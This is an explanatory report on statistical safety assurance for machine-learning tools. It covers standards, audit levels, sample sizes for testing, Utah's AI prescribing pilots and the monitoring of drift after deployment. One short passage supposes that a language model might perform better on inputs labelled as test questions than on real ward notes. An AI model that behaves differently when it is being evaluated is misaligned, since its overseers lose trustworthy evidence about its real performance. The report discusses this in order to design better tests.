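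Carmakers use a separate document for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, alongside two older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a study of software that estimates battery charge, explains how the three fit together. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that cannot see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800 adds safety requirements for the AI system itself. It supplements the hazard analysis and levels of ISO 26262, so an AI component takes its level from the function it serves.

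### Assurance levels for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assurance level" in another sense. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels for independent audits of companies that build the most capable AI models. The levels grade how confident readers can be in the auditor's findings. Auditors rely largely on information from the company at the lower levels and have enough access to rule out significant deception at the highest.

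A company could pass a superficial audit of a product that can kill, because these audit levels don't depend on how much harm the product can do. A hospital that sees "AI Assurance Level 2" in a sales brochure learns how closely someone examined the maker, which is useful, but not how serious it would be if the tool missed a patient. The numbering could also confuse purchasers, since 1 is the lowest of these audit levels but the strictest level for air traffic software. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

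Their proposal is more explicit about change than most of the safety standards. They warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as makers adjust the model and its software or users change their behaviour. Every finding should therefore state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Safety engineers could adopt this rule with any scheme of levels.

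### Whether levels carry over to learned models

EASA and the SAE–EUROCAE committee believe that existing assurance levels can carry over to machine learning if regulators limit the severity of possible failures. This approach makes practical sense because engineers can assess the hazard of a function without knowing how the software works, and a limit keeps undiscovered errors from causing the worst accidents while the industry gains experience. Companies can also keep their existing standards for the rest of the system.

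However, the experience may not be enough to justify raising the ceiling. Aviation's probability limit for Level B failures is 100 times stricter than for Level C, so a good record at Level C would not demonstrate most of the extra reliability that Level B requires. A firm ceiling also gives makers a reason to rate failures as less severe. And it does more harm in some industries than in others, since refusing the hospital tool could leave many deteriorations unnoticed, while an aircraft without a new cockpit tool is already very safe.

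Others want a measured performance target alongside the assurance level. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts the lack of verifiable risk thresholds in AI regulation with the exact methods of aviation software. The contrast is somewhat overstated, because DO-178C gives software no failure rate, but the argument for thresholds is sound. The level would not help a purchaser choose between two versions of the hospital tool that both met all its process objectives, even if one missed 1% of deteriorations and the other 5%.

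Defenders of process levels can reply that a measured rate is easy to misuse. A maker could reach the target by testing on easy cases or on patients from the training data, and the best protection against this is to check how it collected and separated the data. This is a reason to keep process levels, but a target is still needed. EASA's definition of learning assurance already requires "a specified level of performance", and Pai expects regulators to want both a process level and a target.

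A more radical view is that a safety case should replace process levels because they reveal so little about a learned function. AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York, shows how this could work. Its six stages run from defining the scope and safety requirements, through data, training and verification, to deployment. At each stage, developers write down a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. A reviewer can then see why a test matters, which a completed checklist may not show. The approach is particularly attractive while regulators set objectives without specifying methods, since developers have to justify their choices anyway.

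British researchers have used this type of safety argument for a digital twin, a detailed simulation of UK airspace for training AI air traffic controllers. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) explains that no detailed standards existed for such a system. It was also unclear whether to assure the simulation and the AI controllers separately or together, because their interaction could produce unexpected behaviour. The researchers began with the simulation alone, so the argument does not yet establish that the controllers are safe.

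The weakness of safety cases is that their quality depends on who writes and reviews them. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked a severity analysis, so reviewers could not tell how strong its evidence needed to be. An assurance level sets the required strength of evidence before anyone writes the argument, and it lets purchasers compare products from different makers. Even the digital twin's developers used an assurance scheme. For the parts that use machine learning, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) relied especially on EASA's guidance.

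A safety case is therefore more useful for combining the level and the target than for replacing either. It can also include the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. Suppose the hospital's highest acceptable miss rate is 2%. The tool misses 0.5% of medical deteriorations and 5.5% of surgical ones, so it would reach that limit when surgical patients made up 30% of the total. The safety case could limit its conclusion to a surgical share below 30% and unchanged miss rates for the two groups. The hospital could check the surgical share every month from its admission records, but it would need new test evidence to check the miss rates.

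## How much testing a level requires

How much testing a tool needs depends mainly on the highest failure rate its buyer will accept. A safety target limits how often harm may occur, so engineers first have to turn it into a requirement that testers can measure.

### From a safety target to a limit for each image

Pai sets a failure limit for the learned sign detector in a camera system that warns pilots about No Entry signs. The warning may fail at most once per 1,000 flight hours, and the detector's share of this limit is a missed sign on 2 flights in 10,000.

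The detector has several chances to find each sign. At the highest taxiing speed, about 15 metres per second, the aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 metres while it brakes. If the detector can recognise a sign from 85 metres away, it has the remaining 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to find it, and it processes 12 images in that time.

The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore misses the sign only if the detector fails on 7 or more. If the detector has the same chance *p* of failing on each image, and the failures are independent, the probability of missing the sign is:

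P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(12 − *k*), for *k* from 7 to 12

C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 12.4%. To leave a margin, Pai requires the detector to fail on at most 10% of images. At that rate, the system would miss about 1 sign in 20,000.

This limit depends on the confirmation threshold. If five detections were enough, the detector could fail on about 17% of images and still meet the target, but false detections could then trigger an alert more easily. Pai's calculation does not yet cover false detections, and he acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

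The formula also assumes that the detector is no more likely to fail on an image after failing on the previous one. Pai accepts that this is untrue. The images show the same sign within about a second, so they look very similar, and glare could make the detector fail on all of them.

Suppose the detector fails on all 12 images of 10% of signs and on no images of the others. It fails on 10% of images, so it meets the requirement for single images. But it also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

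Pai argues that engineers can still assume independence when they set the requirement, provided that testers verify it with realistic, related images. Testers need to count missed signs as well as missed images, because a good result on single images does not show how often the whole system fails.

Pai also estimates that testing the detector alone would take at least 26,393 independent images for 99.9% confidence that the measured failure rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one. His bound works for any distribution of data, so it is pessimistic, and a common approximation gives about 6,800. In either case, 12 images of one sign do not count as 12 independent images.

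### How many tests without a failure

Suppose a tool fails on a share *p* of cases. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* choose *n* so that this chance is only 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 2%, *n* is 149, and for 1 in 1,000 it is about 3,000. When *p* is small, *n* is close to 3 ÷ *p*, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests. Showing that a tool meets Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000 would take about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a miss.

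Here, 95% confidence means that a tool with a failure rate of 2% or more would pass at most one time in 20. If 20 makers each submitted a tool that failed on 2% of cases, on average one would pass by luck.

By the same formula, the required testing grows quickly with aviation's levels. Aviation limits how often the failure conditions associated with each level may occur, though it does not assign a failure rate to the software itself.

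| Aircraft level | Limit on the failure condition, per hour | Hours of testing without a failure | Time for one copy running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A hundred copies running at once could complete the Level C test in about four months but would need 34 years for the Level B test. EASA limits learned components to Level C mainly because it lacks experience with them. The test times in the table are another reason for a limit near Level C, since testing alone can hardly support anything stricter.

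A test that allows no failures can also reject good tools. Suppose the hospital group has set the highest acceptable miss rate at 2%, which assumes that staff overlook half of the tool's misses. A tool that misses 1% of deteriorations meets this limit, but it would have only a 22% chance of catching all 149 deteriorations in such a test.

The group can solve this problem by testing more cases and allowing some misses. A tool that misses 2% has less than a 5% chance of passing any of the following tests.

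| Deteriorations tested | Misses allowed | Chance that a tool missing 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% |
| 600 | 6 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% |

The group sees about 27 deteriorations a day, so it could collect 600 in three weeks and 2,000 in about ten weeks. The larger test is worth the wait because the smaller one would reject an acceptable tool 39% of the time. Testers should also choose the number of cases before they start. If they keep adding cases until the result looks good, a bad tool has many chances to pass.

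### Failures too rare to measure

Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is about 1.1 million years if they test one copy of the system, and 114 years if they test 10,000 copies at once.

Testing takes much less time for systems that receive few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers need 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day. Butler and Finelli warn that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and that testers also need time to check the answers.

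The hospital tool has an advantage because testers can quickly run it on years of old records that show which patients deteriorated. But they cannot speed up the arrival of new patients. To show a miss rate below one in a million, they would need 3 million deteriorations, or 300 years of the group's patients.

Fixing errors during the test does not remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined failures in a command-and-control system whose developers corrected faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time increased about twelvefold, but average time between failures increased less than fourfold. Testing tends to expose the most frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000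 years of running.

A hospital that uses two tools would have to test them together to learn how often both miss the same deterioration. Multiplying their separate failure rates works only if the tools fail independently, in which case two tools that each missed 1% of deteriorations would both miss only one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. For example, both tools could miss a patient whose nursing records have gaps.

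Daniels and Tudor note that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, the strictest level. According to the standard, however, this kind of testing can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates. By contrast, a few months of records are enough for the hospital's 2% limit.

### What earlier evidence can add

Testers can use Bayesian reasoning to combine new results with what they already know. They begin with a prior, which is their estimate of how likely each possible failure rate is, and update it after each test. If their prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, they need 148 tests without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate is below 2%. This is almost the same number as before, because this prior adds very little information.

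A more informative prior can reduce the amount of testing required. Suppose another hospital has tested the same tool on 300 deteriorations and found three misses. If that hospital's patients and procedures were equivalent, the group could count those results in full. The group would then need only 300 more deteriorations, with no more than three misses, to support the 2% limit.

The group would probably have to discount the outside results, since the real tool that Churpek and colleagues tested performed worse in one health system than in another. If each outside case counted as half a local one, the group would need about 450 more deteriorations. The size of the discount is a judgement, so the group should record its reasons before it sees its own results.

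Prior evidence helps much less when failures must be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini show that if testers start with no relevant knowledge and a program runs for *t* hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. If testers wanted an even chance of a million hours but could test for only 1,000, they would essentially have to believe before testing that the program could run for a million hours without failing.

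That belief could come from the quality of the development process, which is what an assurance level measures. But Littlewood and Strigini found that this evidence is weak too. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects, and testers know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is:

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

After ten successes, the formula gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the new project will meet its target. An 8% chance of missing the target is too high for a system that must almost never fail. The 92% may also be an overestimate, because the formula assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones.

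The choice of prior can matter more than the tests. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who wants to be about 99% sure that software will work the next 46 times it is needed. If the assessor treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough.

A more cautious assessor might state only how likely the failure probability is to lie within each of three ranges, then assume the worst case consistent with those statements. In one example, this assessor needs about 47,000 tests, even though the two assessors agree on the probability of each range. A single failure raises the totals to about 9,200 for the less cautious assessor and 52,000 for the more cautious one.

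Earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, cited by Salako and Muhammad, found that after developers fix the fault behind a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair made no difference than to start counting again from zero. This also discourages a maker from repairing and retesting a tool until it passes by luck.

Long runs without a failure can even reduce confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who starts with 75% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. The assessor wants to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. If the tests are independent, every success makes the assessor more confident. But if the assessor allows that one success may make the next more likely, confidence rises at first and eventually falls.

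In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, the assessor ends up more confident after a few failures than after none. This is because a very long run of successes could mean that the system is reliable, but it could also mean that the tests are too easy or that the method of checking answers misses failures.

This result depends on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so it does not mean that a tool with a perfect record is probably bad. But it gives testers a good reason to check their tests. If earlier evidence put the hospital tool's miss rate at 1%, the tool would have only about two chances in a billion of catching 2,000 deteriorations in a row. Testers who saw it do so should look for a mistake, such as test patients who were also in the training data.

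### Testing a tool that changes its answers

Repeating a test on a deterministic tool adds no information about its miss rate. For a non-deterministic tool, repeats are useful, but they cannot replace new cases.

The uncertainty in a measured failure rate has two sources. Some cases are harder than others, and the tool may also answer the same case differently from run to run. With *n* cases and *m* runs of each, the variance of the measured rate, a standard measure of uncertainty, is:

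Variance = *B* ÷ *n* + *W* ÷ (*n* × *m*)

*B* is the variation between cases, and *W* is the variation between runs of the same case. Running each case more times reduces only the part that contains *W*, while testing more cases reduces both parts.

Liu and colleagues gave emergency cases to six language models, running each case three times per model. Their counts imply that 27 of the 324 case-model pairs produced a dangerous answer in one run, 4 in two runs, and 3 in all three. Overall, 4.5% of answers were dangerous, but when one run of a pair gave a dangerous answer, another run of the same pair had about a 30% chance of giving one too.

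With that much similarity between runs, testing 100 cases ten times each would give about as much information on the overall rate as testing 300 cases once. However many times the same 100 cases were repeated, they would give no more information than about 380 cases tested once. These figures combine the results of six models, so the exact numbers would differ for another tool.

Repeated runs are more useful for checking whether a tool is safe on a single case. If the tool gives a dangerous answer in one run out of ten, testers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Doing this for 600 cases would take 17,400 runs, and somebody would have to judge every answer. A better plan is to run most cases once and repeat those where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

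Testers must also decide how to score a case when repeated runs give different answers. In Liu's study, 4.5% of all answers were dangerous, but 10.5% of the case-model pairs produced at least one dangerous answer in three runs. The lower figure is relevant to a doctor who asks once, while the higher one is more relevant if doctors ask the same question several times and might act on any of the answers.

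The runs should take place under normal working conditions. Other users' requests can change a language model's output, so a test on a quiet server may make the tool look more consistent than it will be when the server is busy.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah reduces human review as the number of patients grows. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

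In the pilot, a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the prescriptions after the AI has issued them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The AI is therefore a decision-support tool for only the first 100 patients, because after that it issues prescriptions without waiting for a physician's approval.

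If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500, they could be confident that it was below about 0.6%. These samples are too small to reliably reveal rare errors. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring among the first 500.

Such limits may be reasonable for acne creams, because most errors would probably do little harm and the short list prevents the AI from prescribing more dangerous drugs. They would be much too weak for a drug that could kill a patient who shouldn't take it. The number of reviewed cases should therefore depend on how severe the worst error could be, as an assurance level does.

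The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every error. If they noticed only half, 100 prescriptions with no reported errors would support a limit of about 6% instead of 3%. Physicians who see the AI's choice first may be inclined to accept it, so the state could ask some of them to choose a treatment before seeing it. The first patients might also be younger or healthier than later ones.

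The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the arrangement to 12 months unless the parties extend it. It grants relief from certain rules but does not endorse the AI. The time limit is a useful safeguard because it gives the state a natural point to examine all the evidence.

*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore, describes another Utah pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and then about 10% of later ones at random. Counting each class separately is a good idea because an AI that handles blood-pressure drugs well may still make mistakes with antidepressants.

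If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, that would support an upper limit of about 1.2% on the error rate for that class. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, they would have to check about 3,000 renewals without finding an error. If they checked 10% of renewals, the AI would have issued about 30,000 by then.

### Whether the tests represent real use

All these calculations assume that testers draw their cases from the operating profile, the mix of cases the tool meets in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between testing to find errors and testing to estimate how often they occur. Difficult or unusual cases are good for finding errors, but testers who use only such cases will probably overestimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

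Testing based on the operating profile is established practice for conventional software. Dong and colleagues considered it still at an early stage for machine learning and knew of only two other recent studies that explicitly used the profile in testing. They say testers should also check whether small changes to an input alter the answer, because learned models can be fragile even where their average performance is good.

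An average can also hide a weak subgroup. In a representative test of 600 deteriorations, about 540 would occur in medical patients and 60 in surgical ones. If the invented tool missed three in each group, its overall miss rate would be 1%, but its surgical miss rate would be 5%. With so few surgical cases, the true surgical rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

Even if the tool caught all 60 surgical deteriorations, the result would support a limit of only about 5% for that group. To support a 2% limit, the hospital would need at least 149 surgical deteriorations without a miss. If it collected cases only as they occurred, it would have to wait for about 1,500 deteriorations in total.

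The hospital can save time by deliberately including more surgical patients and then correcting for their true share. Suppose it tests 200 medical and 200 surgical deteriorations, and the tool misses 1 of the medical cases (0.5%) and 11 of the surgical ones (5.5%). The simple average is 3%, which is wrong for this hospital. Surgical patients account for 10% of its deteriorations, so the correct figure is:

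0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use a similar method for components such as the object detectors in cars. They divide driving conditions into situations, such as rain at night, record successes and failures separately for each, and weight the results by how often each situation occurs. When they applied the method to an object detector, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden.

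This approach becomes harder as testers add conditions. Three conditions with two values each produce eight situations, but ten produce 1,024, and many of those would contain few or no test cases. The hospital should therefore choose a small number of groups that are likely to differ in risk, such as surgical patients or patients with incomplete records.

A large sample cannot compensate for testing on the wrong patients. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, distinguish between uncertainty in a measurement and uncertainty about whether the evidence is valid and complete. More cases reduce the first kind, but testing a tool on 10,000 medical patients would show little about how it performs on surgical ones. Burton and Herd conclude that developers need to justify the relevance of their test data as well as report their numbers.

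The wording around a task may also affect how well a language model does it. A model might do better on a case labelled as a test question than on the same facts in a nurse's hurried notes.

Suppose a model made errors in 1% of its answers to the labelled test questions but 2% of its answers based on the notes. A test that used only the labelled questions would give an error rate half as high as the one staff would see on the wards.

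The invented tool's risk estimates come from numbers in patients' records, so this problem would mainly affect any written summary that a language model added to an alert. The hospital could test the summaries by giving the model cases both as labelled test questions and as ordinary ward records. If it used different patients for each format, it would need about 2,300 per format for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. Using the same patients for both would usually require fewer. Shadow operations would also help, because the test cases would arrive in exactly the same form as real ones.

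## Detecting drift after deployment

Test evidence reflects the patients, equipment and working habits present during testing. An assurance level stays valid only if the organisation notices when any of these changes enough to matter. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

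### Four kinds of drift

Sometimes only the distribution of inputs changes, which is p(*x*) in Pai's formula. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to choose chronically ill patients for regular follow-up by nurses. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test. Clalit then re-ran the model with and without a correction for the shift. According to the paper, the shift could have affected the final risk score if the model had given the test more weight. This suggests that the shift did little harm.

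The condition that a tool predicts can also become more or less common. The US Veterans Health Administration ranks more than 5 million veterans by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined 27.8 million observations from 2016 to 2021. The share of veterans with either outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The threshold studied always flags the top 10% as high risk, so fewer real cases meant more false flags. The share of flags that were correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the number of false flags rose by an estimated 18,288. Several inputs also shifted over this period, so the change in frequency may not explain the whole decline.

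The relation between inputs and outcomes can change too. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) studied a calculator that estimates the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. A monitoring test applied to records from the pandemic raised an alarm because patients with a given score no longer had the same rate of nausea as before. A continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. With this kind of drift, the correct answer for some inputs changes while a frozen model's output stays the same, so w(*x*) changes.

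Finally, users can change how they act on the output. Feng and colleagues describe TREWS, a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. How likely clinicians were to interact with its alerts depended on their previous experience of them. Such changes can affect safety even if w(*x*) and p(*x*) stay the same. At the invented hospital, a tool that consistently missed 3% of deteriorations would become unacceptable if nurses went from overlooking a fifth of its misses to overlooking half.

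### Monitoring errors once outcomes are known

A control chart plots errors over time against a limit that triggers an alarm. The hospital group sees about 820 deteriorations in 30 days, so a tool that misses 1% of them should miss about eight. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, so the alarm triggers at 17 misses.

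If the miss rate rises to 3%, the group should expect about 25 misses in 30 days and has a 96% chance of seeing at least 17. If the rate stays at 1%, a false alarm should occur about once in 18 years. But a single hospital with a tenth of the group's patients would need about ten months to record the same number of deteriorations, 820.

The chart is much less sensitive to small changes. The surgical centre in the earlier example raised the miss rate from 1% to 1.5%, or about 12 misses a month. The chance of reaching 17 misses in any month is then only 12%, so the alarm would take more than eight months on average to go off.

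A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead of judging each month separately. After each deterioration, the hospital could update a score *S* as follows:

new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − 0.018)

Here *x* is 1 if the tool missed the deterioration and 0 if it caught it. The score tends to fall back to zero when the miss rate is 1%, but climbs when the rate is 3%. With the alarm set at a score of 6.5, false alarms would occur about once in 20 years. The test would detect a rise to 3% after an average of about 490 deteriorations, or 18 days, while the monthly chart would take about a month.

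This score would still take about nine months to detect a rise to 1.5%. A score designed for this smaller change, which subtracts about 0.012 each time and has a higher alarm threshold, would take about five months with the same rate of false alarms. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance how large a change matters.

FDA researchers Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between detection speed and false alarms in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*. They simulated a fall in the average of a performance measure from 0.86 to 0.83. The most sensitive settings detected the fall after 26.5 days on average but gave a false alarm about every 404 days. The strictest settings gave a false alarm about every 171 years but took 424 days to detect the fall. An abstract from SPIE, an optics society, describes AIM-CU,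 a tool that calculates suitable settings from the false-alarm rate a hospital will accept.

No single alarm threshold is right everywhere. *KAISEN* (2026) tried three on 48 runs with simulated drift, and none detected the drift in every run. It recommends fixing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, using data from the hospital's own patients. Prathapan and colleagues add that the test needs a stable starting period. If the tool is already getting worse during that period, the hospital will mistake poor performance for normal performance.

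Monitoring each patient group separately can reveal drift that the overall average hides. In simulations of an AI system for breast-cancer detection, *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) found that CUSUM charts detected lasting changes quickly with few false alarms. But detecting drift takes longer in small groups. The hypothetical hospital group, for example, would need ten months to record 820 deteriorations among surgical patients.

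The hospital can often detect a change in calibration sooner, because every patient supplies evidence, including those who never deteriorate. If the tool gives 1,000 patients a 2% risk, about 20 should deteriorate, and an alarm set three standard deviations higher would go off at 34. If the real risk had doubled to 4%, the alarm would have roughly an 85% chance of going off. If a fifth of the group's 200,000 yearly admissions received a 2% estimate, the group would have 1,000 such patients in about nine days.

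### Monitoring before outcomes are known

Some outcomes take weeks to appear, so monitors also use signals that are available immediately. One is how far recent inputs have moved from the training data. *SafeML*, a method for measuring this while a system is running, can use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one set of values must move to match another. If every oxygen reading in a ward's records rose by two points, the distance for that measurement would be two.

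*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeML to a simulated convoy of automated vehicles that read road signs. The software compares the distance for a new image with the distances for random samples of ordinary data. It flags the image if, in any of the three colour channels, a distance at least as large would occur by chance no more than 1% of the time. It would therefore flag between 1% and 3% of ordinary images. A Bayesian network, which calculates how several uncertain factors affect one another, then estimates the current risk from the warning, the vehicle's speed, its gap to the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors.

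*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a similar estimate for automated parking, which combines uncertainty about the object detector with measured conditions such as fog, light and rain. A hospital could combine the model's uncertainty with missing observations and late laboratory results in the same way. These estimates are useful because they connect a statistical warning to a possible accident, but they depend on the probabilities that engineers put into the network and can leave out conditions that nobody thought to include.

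Out-of-distribution detection looks for individual inputs that are unlike the training data, such as a child's record in a tool for adults. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends that engineers specify how many unfamiliar inputs a detector must catch and how many false alarms it may raise. Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high. The invented tool produces 9.2 million scores a year, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would raise about 250 false alarms a day. The detector would also miss cases where the input looks ordinary but the model is wrong.

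A change in the inputs may be harmless, as it was at Clalit. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests of input distributions do not measure the model's performance, so they can cause false alarms and unnecessary retraining.

Other methods therefore examine the model's confidence, or how much several models disagree. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement method called D3M. It creates many slightly different versions of the model's final layer and records the largest share of cases on which any version disagrees with the main model. Developers first repeat this measurement on ordinary data to learn the normal range. After deployment, the method raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in 90% of those trials.

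The researchers compared D3M with seven other methods on three datasets where performance was known to have fallen, using a false-alarm level of 10%. The table shows how often five of the methods detected the decline using 50 cases.

| Method | What it measures | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-D | Distance between old and new inputs | 27% | 5% | 69% |
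| Relative Mahalanobis | Distance of each input from the training data | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Deep Ensemble | Uncertainty across several models | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | Disagreement between models | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | Disagreement among versions of one model | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The disagreement methods did best overall, while the two distance methods almost never detected the problem in the photographs. D3M's results on the heart records varied widely between runs. Unlike Detectron, D3M doesn't need the training data after deployment, which helps when those data are private.

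The hospital group admits 50 patients about every two hours. If it ran one of these tests on each batch, a 10% false-alarm rate would produce about one false alarm a day. To get fewer, it would need larger batches or a stricter threshold.

None of these methods can detect drift when only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. If the same kinds of records arrive but the patients' real risks have changed, a frozen model gives the same outputs with the same confidence, so detecting the change requires data on patients' outcomes.

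The hospital can also re-run a fixed set of test cases on a schedule. A frozen, deterministic tool should give identical answers each time, so any difference means the software has changed. Differences are harder to interpret with language models. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 gave different answers to 25.5% of questions from a radiology exam when researchers repeated them months later. Some of those differences may have come from random variation between runs, so testers should run each case several times on each date. They should also check whether the new answers are worse. Fixed cases are good for detecting changes that a supplier hasn't announced, but they miss drift in the patient population.

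### Why an alert hides its own error rate

Outcome monitoring has a serious flaw when the tool works well. If an alert brings a nurse to the bedside and treatment prevents the deterioration, the hospital's records show a patient who received an alert and stayed well, so the alert looks like a false alarm.

Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, illustrated this with records from King's College Hospital in London. They compared how well haemoglobin and age, each used alone, predicted death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin can signal dangerous bleeding, yet it predicted death no better than chance, while age did much better. The researchers attribute this to the fact that staff can treat the causes of low haemoglobin but cannot change a patient's age. A hospital that chose a warning system using these figures could send doctors to its oldest patients instead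 of those it could save.

Suppose 10,000 patients would deteriorate each year without an alert. The tool flags 9,900 of them and misses 100. If treatment prevents half of the flagged deteriorations, the records will contain the other 4,950 plus the 100 misses. The measured miss rate will be 100 ÷ 5,050, or about 2%, although the real rate is 1%.

This error can also conceal drift. If the tool later misses 200 patients, and staff have become so used to alerts that their response no longer prevents any deteriorations, the records will contain 200 misses among 10,000 deteriorations. The measured rate is still 2%, although the tool misses twice as many patients.

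Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated tools whose real performance never changed. When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of events that the tool caught was off by about 40%, and the measured share of alerts that were right was off by about 65%. The researchers corrected this by estimating how many events the alerts had prevented. In terms of the hospital example, their formula is:

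Real miss rate = missed deteriorations ÷ (recorded deteriorations + prevented deteriorations)

This gives 100 ÷ (5,050 + 4,950), or 1%. The correction worked well in the simulations, but it requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully test the assumptions behind that estimate. The method also covers only tools that make one prediction per patient, whereas the hospital tool updates its score throughout a stay.

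Another option is to withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them, but this is hard to justify for a tool that can prevent deaths. If the group did this for 1% of patients, about 100 deteriorations a year would occur without an alert. If staff overlooked 20% of them and the delay seriously harmed 10% of those, two more patients a year would suffer serious harm. It would also take more than eight years to collect 820 such deteriorations.

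Feng and colleagues showed that a hospital can monitor for drift using only the patients who did not receive extra treatment, if the recorded information accounts for who gets treated or any remaining bias stays constant. But when clinicians trust the tool too much, they treat nearly everyone it flags. Few untreated high-risk patients remain, so drift takes longer to detect.

For the invented hospital, the simplest improvement is to track misses per 1,000 admissions alongside the miss rate, because successful alerts do not change how many patients deteriorate without an alert. This count can still rise because patients are sicker, or fall because nurses notice and treat more of the patients the tool misses, so an alarm about the count is a reason to read the records.

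Alerts can also make a tool look better than it is. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) warns that a hospital may be more likely to readmit a patient because an algorithm predicted readmission. The invented tool counts a move to intensive care as a deterioration, so if a cautious doctor moves a patient there because of an alert, that alert would count as correct.

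### What happened to deployed tools

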